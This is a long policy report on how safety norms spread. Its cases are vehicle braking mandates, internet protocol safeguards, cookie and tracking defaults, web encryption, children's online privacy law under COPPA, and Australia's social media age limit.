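Automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when the car detects an imminent collision, could do more for people outside the car. In 2016, 20 manufacturers promised to install it in at least 95% of their new light vehicles. They have now met the last of their targets, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). The promise required little of these systems, which could qualify by slowing the car by 10 miles an hour in a single low-speed test. Many current systems do much better, partly because IIHS has made its published tests harder.

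The federal standard is far stricter. It requires cars to avoid hitting another vehicle at speeds of up to 62 miles an hour and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. Manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply, but in November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the deadline to September 2031. The agency's tests of 2025 models had found that current systems struggle at high speed and in poor light (NHTSA, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposal "an unnecessary delay" (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). If systems that meet the standard spread through the fleet as air bags did, and manufacturers do not comply early, about four fifths of cars would meet the standard in 2041 instead of 2039.

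Such delays are common. Between 2012 and 2015 Congress ordered NHTSA to write 22 rules, and by 2022 the agency had finished six, all late, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). NHTSA's staff fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026.

A rule on impaired drivers is also overdue. In 2021 Congress told NHTSA to require technology in new cars that can detect an impaired driver and prevent or limit driving, but the agency missed the November 2024 deadline for a final standard. Social media users have spread the claim that the government will be able to switch off new cars remotely from 2027. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* and Hughes's *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (2026) both rejected it. Public resistance might still block the rule, although the 1974 ban would not, because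 it covers only seat belt interlocks. This time the resistance has begun before manufacturers have had to install anything.

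## Internet protocols and browser defaults

Unlike seat belts, many internet safeguards work only if the computer at the other end has them too, so nobody gains much by installing them alone. Engineers have spent decades adding some of these safeguards, and the work is about half done. A few other changes, which one party could make on its own, reached most users within about five years.

A protocol is a set of rules that lets computers from different makers exchange information. The rules for email, for example, fix the order in which two mail servers exchange commands and where the sender's address goes. If only one server adopts new rules, the message may not get through. Changing a protocol can therefore require software companies, network operators, website owners and makers of home routers to cooperate, though most of them have no contract with one another. The Internet Engineering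 Task Force (IETF), a standards body open to any engineer, publishes most of the rules but cannot make anyone follow them.

### What the designers left out

David Clark's *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (1988) ranks the goals of the internet's designers. Their overall aim was to connect existing networks. Of the seven more detailed goals below it, the first was that communication should continue when parts of the network failed, and the last was that operators should be able to account for who had used what. The US military was funding the work, and in wartime delivering messages matters more than tracking who should pay for them. Clark thought the designers of a commercial network would have reversed the positions of these two goals.

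Security is not among the seven goals in Clark's paper, which appeared in August 1988. That November the Morris worm, a student's self-copying program, disabled thousands of computers. Around 2008 Clark drew up a list of requirements for a future internet and put security first. When he added a commentary to the original paper in 2013, he noticed that the goals had left security out, found this odd, and could not reconstruct what he and his colleagues had been thinking.

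### One switch in 1983, four unfinished repairs

The US Defense Department set a single date for the largest change to the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner. It ordered every computer on the network to move to TCP/IP, the protocols the internet still uses, on 1 January 1983. During 1982 the network's managers turned off the old protocol for a day, and later for two, to show they were serious. Some sites still needed a few extra months.

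Engineers call such a date a flag day. The early network had a few hundred computers, and Thaler and Aboba (2008) noted in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, a review for the board that oversees internet standards, that this was few enough to make a flag day manageable. But if each of 300 sites had had an independent 99% chance of being ready, the chance that all of them would be ready was only about 5%. The order worked because the managers could cut off sites that weren't ready. Today's internet has more than 70,000 separately run networks, and nobody has that power over all of them.

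Later repairs have had to spread one network at a time. The table gives rounded figures for about 2025, from public counts by Google, the US standards agency NIST, the address registry APNIC, the .com operator Verisign and the email security company EasyDMARC.

| Repair | Weakness | First standard | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender checks for email (SPF, DKIM, DMARC) | Anyone can write a false sender's address | 2006 | About half of 1.8 million popular domains have a DMARC policy |
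| Secure routing (RPKI) | A network can claim to be the way to someone else's addresses | 2012 | More than half of routes have a signed record, and networks serving about a quarter of users reject false claims |
| Secure domain names (DNSSEC) | A forged reply can send a user to the wrong website | 1997, rewritten in 2005 | About 5% of .com names have signatures, and about a third of users have a provider that checks them |
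| IPv6 | The old system has too few addresses | 1995 | Nearly half of Google's users |

The routing weakness can affect any household. In February 2008 Pakistan's main telecoms company tried to block YouTube within the country by announcing a false route to it. The announcement spread abroad, and YouTube became unreachable in much of the world for about two hours.

When a safeguard requires two parties to act, half-finished adoption gives less than half the protection. A signature on a domain name helps only users whose provider checks it. If 5% of .com names are signed and a third of users have a provider that checks, only about 1.7% of pairings of a user and a name are protected. The first website owner to sign and the first provider to check therefore each gain almost nothing. The Dutch registry addressed this by offering a discount on signed names, and well over half of .nl names are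 now signed. Routing security depends less on widespread adoption, because a large network that rejects false routes also protects the smaller networks that rely on it.

IPv6 shows how slowly a basic protocol can change, though it mainly concerns capacity rather than safety. The share of Google's users on IPv6 rose from roughly 30% in 2020 to 47% in 2025, a growth constant of about 0.15 a year, the same as for electricity in American homes a century earlier. IPv6 replaces the address format that all the equipment along a route has to understand, and for years networks that adopted it also had to run the old system.

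Network address translation (NAT), an easier fix, also removed much of the urgency. It lets a home router share one address among all the family's devices. According to Thaler and Aboba, NAT spread easily because a household could use it without coordinating with anyone, even its internet provider. NAT also became a safety default that nobody had planned. It gave homes some protection because outsiders cannot easily start a connection to a device behind the router, although it broke some applications.

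### Why insecure protocols spread first

Thaler and Aboba compared the histories of successful and unsuccessful protocols. Early success depended most on meeting a real need and letting people adopt the protocol gradually, with some benefit to those who went first. Security made little difference at that stage. The first version of the web, for example, could not protect a credit card number and sent passwords in readable form. Attackers target a protocol only once enough people use it to make it worth attacking, so people discover the harm through use, as in Gans's model of adoption.

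Wi-Fi went through the same process in people's homes. Its first security system, WEP, used its encryption method badly, and by 2001 researchers had shown how to break it. WEP had still spread widely because it was the only protection available and each household could turn it on independently. Engineers could not repair WEP itself, but the Wi-Fi standard left room for a replacement, which arrived in 2003. Some families could not switch because their devices did not support the replacement. The original Nintendo DS, a games console released in 2004, could use only WEP, so parents who wanted to get it online had to keep using the weak system.

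The history of SSH, a protocol for logging in to a distant computer, suggests that designers could have failed if they had insisted on strong security from the beginning. SSH's more demanding rivals needed a central server for keys, or an exchange of keys beforehand. SSH let people accept an unfamiliar computer's key the first time they connected. Experts criticised this "leap of faith", but users liked it and chose SSH over its rivals. The first version had a flaw that let an attacker intercept the connection between the two computers, and the second version corrected this and other faults.

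Thaler and Aboba rely on a small number of cases that they selected and judged after the outcome was known. These cases cannot establish how much security a new protocol can include before people choose something easier. But they are evidence against the idea that the early internet's designers could have added security without a tradeoff, since a more secure design that few people adopted would have protected few people.

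### Options that stop working when nobody uses them

Designers often leave space in a protocol for later additions, but this often fails, even though it resembles the flexibility that Collingridge recommended and should be easy in software. Thomson and Pauly (2021) explain why in *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms*. Suppose that for ten years every message carries the number 1 in a certain field. Programmers test their products against real traffic, so some write software that rejects any other number, and nobody notices. When a browser maker sends the number 2, some connections fail. Users see that the new browser fails where the old one worked, so the browser maker withdraws the change.

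Every data packet on the internet has a field for the version of the Internet Protocol, but in practice engineers could not rely on that field to introduce IPv6 and had to mark its packets with a different label outside the packet. Firewalls and similar devices between the two ends of a connection add to the difficulty, because they may also reject what they do not recognise. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, had this problem with version 1.3. Its designers left the previous version's number in the usual place and put the real one elsewhere, so that old equipment would let the connection through.

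Thomson and Pauly's main remedy is to keep using the parts of a protocol that were designed to allow changes. Email software constantly meets new kinds of header, so it has to ignore those it does not understand, and engineers can still add more. Where real changes are rare, software can send meaningless values at random, a practice called "greasing", so that engineers find faulty equipment early. Greasing has exposed some faults in TLS, but it tests only a small part of what a real change would need.

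Enough effort can also restore an option that has stopped working. For years, the companies that run domain name servers made allowances for other servers that mishandled an extension to the domain name system. In 2019 they agreed on a date to stop. This second flag day succeeded, although it took enormous coordination and cut off a few servers that had not changed.

Most of this evidence comes from engineers' experience rather than controlled comparisons, and mainly from protocols with relatively few kinds of participant. It still adds something to the economists' case for making adoption reversible. A maker's promise to correct a household product by remote update is more believable if the maker sends updates regularly.

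### A privacy default that browsers ignored

The protocols above lacked safeguards because their designers had other priorities or did not foresee an attack. With cookies, a standards group saw the problem early and wrote down a remedy.

A web server normally handles each request without linking it to earlier requests from the same browser. A cookie is a small piece of text that the server sends to the browser, which returns it on the next visit, so that a shop can keep track of what is in a customer's basket. Netscape, then the leading browser maker, introduced cookies in 1994. A third-party cookie comes from a company other than the one whose site the user meant to visit. For example, a newspaper's page may contain an advertisement from an advertising company's server, which sends a cookie with the advertisement. If the same user opens a shoe shop's page the next day and it contains another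 advertisement from that company, the browser returns the cookie, and the company learns that the same browser visited both sites.

An IETF group noticed this in February 1996. The resulting standard, *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Kristol and Montulli, 1997), required browsers to refuse such cookies. Browsers could offer a setting to allow them, but it had to be off by default.

Advertisers understood how much the default mattered. In March 1997 Dwight Merriman of DoubleClick, an advertising network, asked the group to change the rule because "99% of the population will see no reason to change the default". A member replied that the group had meant to block these cookies unless a user deliberately enabled them. Masinter (1997), who chaired the group, saw no consensus that the group had decided wrongly. Merriman's 99% was a guess, but in 2001 the web analytics company WebSideStory found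 that users had rejected fewer than 1% of cookies in more than a billion page views. Many of those users had probably never heard of cookies, so the low rejection rate is not evidence that they approved.

Netscape and Microsoft left third-party cookies on by default. They gave their browsers away and earned money by selling server software to businesses, many of which wanted targeted advertising. Kristol (1996) had already conceded that the IETF could only suggest how browsers should behave and would have to rely on "public (and, dare I say it, marketplace) pressure". Netscape did add a way to turn third-party cookies off.

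Delay also hurt the standard. The group had mostly finished its text seven months after starting work, but approval and publication took another seven. In that time, Microsoft became a serious competitor to Netscape, and advertising networks, which had barely existed when the group started, became common. The two companies' browsers also handled part of the new standard differently, so the group had to rewrite it. The replacement came out in October 2000 with the same default, and the main browser makers largely ignored it too.

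This rule was early by the usual measure. About 20% of Americans used the internet in 1997, and changing a browser's default would have taken its maker very little engineering work. But the evidence was weak, because Kristol could not point to an actual invasion of privacy when people asked him for one. In January 2000 news broke that DoubleClick, which had merged with a marketing database company, had compiled profiles of 100,000 people without their knowledge. The default was also already entrenched in 1997, because a small industry depended on it even though most Americans were still offline. Publishing the rule sooner might have helped, but the group would still have had no authority over the browser makers.

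### Google's plan and its withdrawal

The IETF has since marked Kristol and Montulli's standard as historic, and a 2011 replacement left the treatment of third-party cookies to browser makers. Van Kesteren and Hofmann (2026), who work for Apple and Google, are still editing a new version, *Cookies*. They acknowledge that cookies have "many historical infelicities" that weaken security and privacy.

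Two browser makers eventually followed the 1997 standard on third-party cookies. Apple's Safari began blocking all of them by default in 2020. Mozilla's Firefox began blocking those from known trackers in 2019 and later prevented the rest from being used to track users between sites. Neither company depended on selling targeted advertising, although Mozilla gets most of its income from Google's payments for search.

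Google, whose Chrome browser has roughly two thirds of the world market, announced in 2020 that it would phase these cookies out within two years. Meanwhile, it developed the Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools that would let advertisers target groups of people with similar interests without following each person around the web. According to Fortune (2024), digital rights campaigners warned that the first of these tools would encourage discrimination, and Google replaced it. The British competition regulator objected that the whole plan would harm competition, and Google postponed the phase-out to late 2024 and then to early 2025. In July 2024, Google dropped the phase-out.

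TechRepublic's *Google Chrome Keeps Third-Party Cookies Settings, Lets Users 'Make an Informed Choice'* describes how Google next planned to ask each user whether to allow third-party cookies. In April 2025, Anthony Chavez announced in *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome* that there would be no separate prompt. According to a summary by the law firm Hunton, Google explained that publishers, developers, regulators and advertisers still disagreed. KampaignLab's *The Privacy Sandbox and What Replaced It* (2026), an account on a marketing website, reports that Google retired the advertising tools in October 2025 and that no new technology replaced them. Power over targeting moved to companies whose users log in to an account.

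Chrome users can still block third-party cookies, but they have to find the option. InternetUA's guide *У Chrome можна вимкнути активність у вебі та блокувати сторонні cookie* (October 2026) directs them through the menu to the privacy settings.

The installed base was hardly an obstacle here, because Google could have changed the default on most of the world's browsers with one update. Google had its own reason to hesitate, since it earns most of its income from advertising, but the British regulator's concern was also real. Google learns a great deal about people from its search engine and YouTube, so blocking third-party cookies would have taken data from its rivals while leaving Google's own in place. A safer default could therefore have strengthened the largest company by 2024, whereas in 1997 several small companies had stood to lose from it.

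European law requires websites to obtain consent for most tracking cookies, so people answer the same question on one site after another. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring websites to respect a choice made once in the browser. From January 2027, a California law will require browsers to offer a setting that tells websites not to sell or share the user's data. Users will still have to turn the setting on, so even this law requires less than the 1997 standard did.

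### How web traffic became encrypted

Encryption stops anyone between a household and a website from reading or altering what passes between them. Browsers have been able to encrypt web traffic since the mid-1990s, although American export rules at first weakened the versions sold abroad. For years most sites used encryption only for payments and passwords. In 2015 between 30% and 45% of the pages people opened in Chrome were encrypted, depending on the device. By about 2020 the share was 95% or more. A starting share of 40% gives a growth constant of about 0.67 a year, higher than for television or any other technology in the earlier comparison.

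The certificate, a digital document that proves a site's identity to the browser, had put off website owners. They had to buy one, install it by hand and remember to renew it. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that opened to the public in December 2015, made certificates free and automatic. It supplies a code for the website's server to display, which only someone in control of the site can arrange, and then issues the certificate. The server's software repeats the process every few weeks to renew the certificate.

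Browser makers also pressed sites to encrypt by restricting some new features to encrypted sites, and in July 2018 Chrome began to label every unencrypted page "Not secure". Google had started to favour encrypted sites slightly in its search results in 2014, a year after Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance had convinced many engineers that encryption was urgent. Because these measures overlapped, nobody can say how much each contributed. Free certificates removed a cost and the warnings gave site owners a reason to encrypt, but either might have had much less effect alone.

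Websites also did not all have to switch to encryption at the same time. Almost every browser in use could already open an encrypted page, so a site that switched protected its visitors immediately and lost very few of them. Similarly, American seat belt laws worked quickly because the belts were already in the cars. Domain name signatures lacked this advantage because most users' internet providers did not check them.

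Email improved in a similar way once a few large companies acted. From February 2024, Google and Yahoo required anyone sending large numbers of messages to their users to adopt the sender checks. Businesses had lost little by ignoring an IETF standard, but they lost customers if their newsletters stopped reaching Gmail. Google reported 65% fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail users in 2024. EasyDMARC found that the share of popular domains with a DMARC policy rose from 27% in 2023 to 48% in 2025, though many of these domains' owners use the policy only to request reports, not to have receivers block forged messages.

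A few sites still lack encryption. In 2025 Google announced that, from October 2026, Chrome would warn all users before opening a public site without it. InternetUA's guide from that month still describes the warning as something users can turn on. Encryption hides a family's browsing from a stranger on the same Wi-Fi network, but the website and its advertisers still receive everything they did before.

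### Apple's tracking prompt

Every iPhone has an identifier that advertisers can use to recognise the same device in different apps. Until April 2021, apps could read it unless the owner had found the setting that prevented this. Apple then began requiring each app to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. If the owner refuses, the app receives a row of zeros instead of the identifier.

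Estimates of how many people agreed ranged from about a fifth to nearly half, depending on the month and on whom the analysts counted. Most people had never changed the old setting, so asking them clearly changed the outcome. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said in February 2022 that Apple's change would reduce its sales that year by about $10 billion.

The iPhone was fourteen years old by then and about a billion were in use. Apple could still change the rule because it controls the App Store and the operating system, which most owners update within months. Developers who disliked the prompt had to comply with it, whereas browser makers had been free to ignore the IETF. Apple also earns most of its money from devices and services rather than from other companies' targeted advertising, so the change cost it little and helped it advertise the iPhone as private.

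Apple's prompt was more effective at blocking one method of tracking than at reducing tracking overall. Konrad Kollnig and colleagues at Oxford compared 1,759 apps before and after the change. The apps contained about as many tracking tools as before, and a few broke Apple's rules by using other details of the phone to work out a shared identifier. Apple could be sure of withholding its own identifier, but it had to rely on inspection and complaints to catch companies that found a substitute.

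A company strong enough to impose a safety norm on others may also write it to suit itself. Apple did not have to show the same prompt for its own advertising, because it said that it did not track people across other companies' products. In March 2025 the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million. The authority accepted the aim of protecting privacy but found that Apple's implementation was neither necessary nor proportionate, and that it particularly harmed small publishers that depend on advertising.

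## Children's online privacy law and the age of 13

In October 1998 the US Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires commercial websites to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13. Unlike the 1997 cookie standard, which its engineers had no way to enforce, COPPA was binding on companies, though it protected only children. It came early in the internet's spread into homes, when about a quarter of American households had access, and more than five years before Facebook launched. COPPA is still in force and is the main reason so many online services set their minimum age at 13.

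### How Congress arrived at 13

Legislators did not have to wait for evidence, because anyone could visit children's websites and see what information they collected. In July 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1998), the American consumer protection agency, told Congress that 89% of the 212 children's sites in its survey collected personal information from children, and only 1% obtained a parent's permission first. In testimony that year, the FTC recommended requiring sites to get a parent's consent to collect information from children aged 12 and under. For older children, sites would have to notify parents and give them a chance to have the information removed.

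Senators Richard Bryan and John McCain introduced a similar bill on 17 July. That first version, the U.S. Senate's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998* (1998), defined "child" as anyone under 16 but required sites to get consent only for those under 13. Sites would have had to notify the parents of 13- to 16-year-olds and let the parents stop the collection or use of the data. The revised text that Bryan explained to the Senate on 7 October dropped the provision for teenagers and defined "child" as anyone under 13.

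A committee report would normally explain such a change, but the committee ran out of time to file one. According to the Congressional Record (1998), Bryan credited the bill's quick progress partly to revisions worked out with marketers, online companies, the FTC, privacy groups and free-speech organisations. The bill's supporters included Disney, AOL and the Direct Marketing Association as well as the American Academy of Pediatrics.

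*Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age* (boyd, Hargittai and colleagues, 2011) reports that public-interest groups encouraged the committee to choose 13, but that the details of the decision are unclear. One of these groups, the Center for Democracy and Technology, had objected that parents would be notified if a 15-year-old asked a women's health clinic for information. The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI) describes 13 as the result of a negotiation between policymakers and industry. The two sides started from the usual rule for marketing to children offline, not from research on how adolescents develop.

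Edward Markey, who championed the law in the House of Representatives and is now a senator, has said that he wanted to require parental consent for everyone aged 16 and under. He said he knew that 13 was too young, but "it was the best I could do", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He may have asked for the higher age in negotiations, but neither the July bill nor the October text required consent for anyone over 12. For teenagers, Congress considered and then dropped a notice to parents and a right to object, rather than a consent requirement.

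### Why it paid not to know

A website directed to children must post a notice of what information it collects and how it uses it. Before collecting anything, it must make a reasonable effort to inform a parent and get permission, for example through a signed form or a credit card. It must then keep the child's data secure and let the parent see it and refuse any further use of it. It may not require a child to give more information than a game or competition needs. There are a few exceptions, such as using a child's email address to answer a single question and then deleting the address.

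A site for the general public has these duties only if it has "actual knowledge" that a particular user is under 13. Bryan gave the example of an online bookshop, which does not become a children's site just because children visit it. A social network could therefore deal with age in several ways, with very different consequences.

| What the company does | What it learns | Its duties under the Act |
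|---|---|---|
| Never asks users' ages | Nothing, unless someone tells it | Usually none |
| Asks for a birth date and refuses under-13s | Only what users type | Usually none for a child who types an earlier year |
| Checks ages independently | Which users are under 13 | Get parents' consent or remove the children |
| Admits children openly | Which users are under 13 | All the duties, for every child |

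Many companies asked for a birth date. FTC staff advised them to ask without hinting at the right answer, and to set a cookie so that a child could not go back and change it. A child who gave a false year at the first attempt got in, and the company could collect the child's data because it did not know the child's real age. COPPA set no minimum age for using a website. It gave companies a reason to announce one, but little reason to enforce it, because a stricter check would have cost money and could only have added to their duties.

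Some services did not ask for a birth date. The Benton Institute's *Where 20 years of child online protection law went wrong* describes popular services that said they were not directed at children and avoided finding out how old their users were. In 2023, 33 state attorneys general accused Meta of collecting data from children it knew to be under 13. In a 2024 speech, Markey cited an internal Meta estimate that Instagram had 4 million users under 13 in 2015, including about 30% of American children aged 10 to 12. He also described allegations that employees had declined to study these users because the research would have shown that they were on the platform.

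A company could still reveal in other ways that it knew it had child users. YouTube had promoted its popularity with young children to toy companies, and in 2019 Google agreed to pay $170 million to settle claims that it had broken COPPA. The law worked better on sites made for children. The Center for Media Education, a campaign group that had supported the law, found that within about a year websites were collecting significantly less data about children.

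### How parents treated Facebook's age limit

In 2011, danah boyd, a researcher at Microsoft and New York University, and her colleagues studied whether children were joining Facebook before its minimum age of 13 without their parents' knowledge. The polling firm Harris Interactive surveyed 1,007 American parents who had a child aged 10 to 14 at home. Each parent answered about one child, and the researchers weighted the results to match the national population of such parents.

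Among parents of 10-year-olds, 19% said their child had a Facebook account. The figure was 32% for 11-year-olds and 55% for 12-year-olds. Overall, 36% of parents said their child had joined before turning 13. Among those who knew of the early sign-up, 68% had helped create the account, so between a fifth and a quarter of all parents surveyed had helped a child get round the rule.

Of the parents who had helped an under-age child join Facebook, 90% said that it had a minimum age. But many parents misunderstood the rule. Among all those who knew of a minimum, 35% thought it was only a recommendation. When asked why it existed, parents often mentioned maturity, adult content or sexual predators, and only two mentioned privacy. The Berkman Klein Center's *How 13 Became the Internet’s Age of Adulthood* (2019) quotes similar findings from the center's own researchers in 2010.

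Nearly nine in ten parents wanted a minimum age for Facebook, and the average age they suggested was 14.9. Yet 78% could think of a situation in which they would let their own child join a service early, most often for school, and half would allow it only under supervision. Such parents were willing to do roughly what COPPA was designed to have them do, which was to decide for their child and supervise the result. They could not do so honestly on Facebook, because it had chosen to ban younger children instead of asking for parental consent.

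A ten-year-old who claims to be 13 will turn 18 in the company's records at the age of 15, and will then lose any protection the company gives to teenagers. By the time a regulator asks for better protection of minors, the company may have millions of child users whom it has recorded as adults.

The survey relied on what parents knew and were willing to admit, and its respondents came from a commercial online panel. But its figure for 12-year-olds is fairly close to Pew's. Pew asked young people themselves and found that 45% of 12-year-olds who were online used a social network.

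The age limit probably delayed some children from joining Facebook, even though it was easy to evade, but the evidence is mixed. If it had held many back, the share of children with an account should have jumped at 13. Boyd and her colleagues found a rise of 23 percentage points between 11 and 12 but only 14 points between 12 and 13, although they had only about 110 to 260 children of each age. Pew, by contrast, found a jump from 45% at 12 to 82% at 13. A European survey also found that social network use by under-13s was generally higher in countries where the leading site had no age limit.

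### How 13 spread

COPPA protects children in the United States, but most companies put its age threshold of 13 in their terms as the minimum age for users everywhere. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2011 that Facebook had its limit only because of COPPA, and that the company would fight the law "at some point". The same few services were popular in much of the world, so an American privacy rule became a minimum age in countries whose legislators had never voted on it. OpenAI later set the same minimum age for ChatGPT.

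The European Union almost set the same age in its data protection law. In 2012 the European Commission proposed requiring parental consent for children under 13, taking the age from COPPA. Negotiators changed it to 16 in late 2015, and after protests they let each country choose an age as low as 13. The resulting General Data Protection Regulation has applied since May 2018. Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands kept 16, France chose 15, Italy and Spain chose 14, and Belgium, Finland, Portugal and Sweden chose 13.

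These ages determine who must consent when a company relies on consent to use a child's data. They do not forbid younger children to open accounts, and most large services kept their minimum at 13. WhatsApp raised its minimum to 16 in the European Union in 2018 and lowered it back to 13 in 2024, so the age was evidently not technically hard to change.

Britain also set 13 as the age at which children can consent to the use of their personal data, but it added separate protection for older children. Ad Law Access' *Cracks in the Privacy Wall Between Kids and Teens* (2021) describes Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, which took full effect in September 2021. The code has 15 standards for online services that children and teenagers are likely to use, including games and connected toys. Companies have to consider these users even if the service is meant for adults. Britain introduced the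 code when social media had long been part of family life, which is evidence that a country can strengthen such rules late without first changing the age of consent.

### What the FTC could update

Congress let the FTC add to the Act's list of personal information by regulation. Cyberwise's *Online Safety Laws for Children and Teens* dates the major updates to 2013 and 2025. In 2013 the FTC added photographs, recordings of a child's voice, location data, and cookies and other identifiers that can track a user across websites. Children's sites therefore needed a parent's consent for such tracking.

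The 2025 update added biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, to the personal information covered. It also requires separate consent before a company passes a child's data to others for purposes such as targeted advertising, and it bars companies from keeping the data indefinitely. Most of these requirements became binding in April 2026.

Neither update changed the age of 13 or the actual-knowledge standard, because both are in the Act itself and only Congress can amend it. The Act required the FTC to review within five years how the law was working, but nobody had to act on the result. The agency considered age verification in its reviews of 2005 and 2010 and recommended no particular action. States also had limited room to experiment, because the Act overrides state requirements that are inconsistent with it.

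### Attempts to protect teenagers

At a Senate hearing in April 2010, two witnesses asked Congress to extend COPPA to 13- to 17-year-olds (Collier, 2010, *Differing views on COPPA*). A third witness, Berin Szoka, opposed this. He and Adam Thierer had argued that a broader law would restrict free speech, impose costs and lead companies to collect more data about children. The last objection is difficult to answer because a company cannot treat 15-year-olds differently without finding out who is 15, which usually means asking adults to prove their age too.

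Members of Congress introduced bills to revise the law in 2011 and 2013, and Markey proposed the first version of "COPPA 2.0" in 2019. The Senate passed a later version 91 to 3 in July 2024, together with the Kids Online Safety Act, a broader bill on the design of online services. The HIPAA Journal's *Children’s Online Privacy Legislation Overwhelmingly Passed by Senate* called them the most significant children's privacy bills the Senate had passed since COPPA. The House never voted on either bill.

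COPPA 2.0 returned to the Senate floor on 5 March 2026 and this time passed by unanimous consent, according to the Congressional Record. It would ban targeted advertising to children and teenagers under 17 and make it harder for companies to ignore signs that a user is young. But teenagers could consent to data collection themselves from the age of 13. Concerned Women for America criticises this in *Do Privacy Protection and Age Verification Have to Be at Odds?*, arguing that 13-year-olds are too young for such decisions. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the two chambers' texts, *COPPA 2.0 redline Senate vs. House* (2026), marks a change in the definition of a child from under 13 to under 14, which would raise the age of parental consent by only one year.

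In late June 2026 the House passed its own online safety package by 267 votes to 117. It left out a "duty of care", a legal duty to protect young users from harm, which senators considered essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Civil liberties campaigners opposed the package, which McKinney (2026), in *The House Passed The KIDS Act—The Senate Should Reject It*, described as an attempt to control Americans' web browsing and private messages.

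A Senate committee approved a rival bill in August (Campbell, 2026, *Senate advances the latest Kids Online Safety Act out of committee*). As of 9 October, the two sides had not agreed (Roll Call, 2026, *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck*), and the age in COPPA was still 13. Representative Erin Houchin hoped to add a minimum age for social media to a compromise after the midterm elections.

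### A weak norm, or the only one that could pass

COPPA can look premature. Its drafters had chat rooms, personal home pages and pen-pal services in mind, and they could not have known how a social network would make money from its users' data. Companies then built their sign-up pages around a typed birth date, parents learned to treat it as a formality, and the European Commission borrowed the age of 13. If Congress had waited ten years, it would have known much more about what children do online.

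Markey gives a political explanation instead. He says lobbyists defeated wider privacy bills in the 1990s, and he then asked Republican colleagues at least to protect children under 13. He has an obvious reason to present his law as the best anyone could get, but Congress passed no general privacy law for adults in the 1990s and has passed none since, which supports his account. Waiting did not lead to a stronger law, even once the harms were better known.

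The 1998 spending law that contained COPPA also included a stricter rule, the Child Online Protection Act, which required commercial websites to keep sexual material away from anyone under 17. The American Civil Liberties Union and others sued, as the US government's International Information Programs reported at the time. Courts blocked the Act, and it never took effect. The Supreme Court did not uphold compulsory age checks on pornographic websites until 2025. A general duty to check ages would probably have faced a similar challenge in 1998, although the comparison is imperfect because COPPA restricts the collection of data rather than the publication of material.

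The political explanation is more convincing for the age of 13. Teenagers lost their protection during a few weeks of negotiation in 1998, before much depended on the age limit. Since then, the obstacles to changing it have been disputes about free speech and between the House and Senate, rather than the cost to companies of changing a number in their terms.

The actual-knowledge standard is a better example of an early rule that became entrenched. It rewarded companies for not knowing their users' ages, and some of those companies grew very large. Markey cites a Harvard study that estimated the major platforms' advertising revenue from young American users at nearly $11 billion in 2022. A company that looked for under-age users would have to sort through years of false birth dates and would lose part of its audience.

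Boyd and her colleagues would rather avoid age-based privacy rules, since a law that protected everyone's data would not require companies to know who was a child. But Congress has repeatedly failed to pass a general privacy law like that. A smaller change might have been possible in 1998. If Congress had let the FTC revise the knowledge standard as well as the list of personal information, the agency could have tightened that standard in 2013, when Facebook already had more than a billion users. Disney and AOL might not have supported that bill, however.

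## Social media age limits introduced after mass use

On 10 December 2025 Australia became the first country to bring in a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. By then, 86% of Australian children aged 10 to 15 were using at least one of the platforms covered, and 52% had their own account, according to *Early days, early insights* (2026), the first report of an evaluation led by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. Unlike the American law that led platforms to set a minimum age of 13, the Australian law gives companies no advantage for not knowing their users' ages. It also covers accounts that children opened years earlier, so it tests whether a government can impose a safety norm on people who already use a technology.

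### What the law requires

Companies must take "reasonable steps" to prevent Australians under 16 from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalties, and parents cannot allow an exception. eSafety considers the law to apply to ten services: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. A court would settle any dispute about that list. Services used mainly for messaging or gaming are exempt.

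Australia's law restricts accounts rather than viewing. In *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?*, Geraghty and Goldstein (2026) point out that even with perfect compliance, a 14-year-old could watch YouTube videos without logging in. The child could not comment, and YouTube could not use an account to personalise what it showed.

Parliament passed the law in November 2024 and gave companies a year to prepare, without telling them which age checks to use. eSafety advised them that asking users to type in their age was not enough. They would also have to find existing under-age accounts, stop children from opening new ones, and let people appeal if their accounts were removed by mistake. eSafety assesses all of a company's measures together. Its compliance report, quoted by AEI, an American think tank, describes the duty as "about systems and processes, not individual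 accounts", so one under-age account does not prove a breach. The maximum fine was initially A$49.5 million. In September 2026 the government doubled it to A$99 million and widened eSafety's powers of investigation, according to GMJ News' *Australia Tightens Social Media Enforcement With $99 Million Penalties* (2026).

### How platforms check age

Companies use several methods of age assurance, often in combination. In *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) report which checks teenagers said they had encountered when surveyed about three months after the law took effect. The last column of the table shows the answers from 14- and 15-year-olds who were still using the restricted platforms.

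| Method | How it works | Main weakness | Share who had met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated age | The user types an age or birth date | A child can type an earlier year | 39% |
| Face estimate | Software estimates age from a selfie or video | It often misjudges people close to the limit | 27% |
| Parent's permission | A parent approves the account | The Australian law makes no exception for it | 13% |
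| Identity document | The user sends a photo of an official document | Some people have none, and others will not share one | 11% |
| Behaviour | Software infers age from activity, such as contact with schoolchildren | It relies on monitoring users and can be wrong | Users do not see it |

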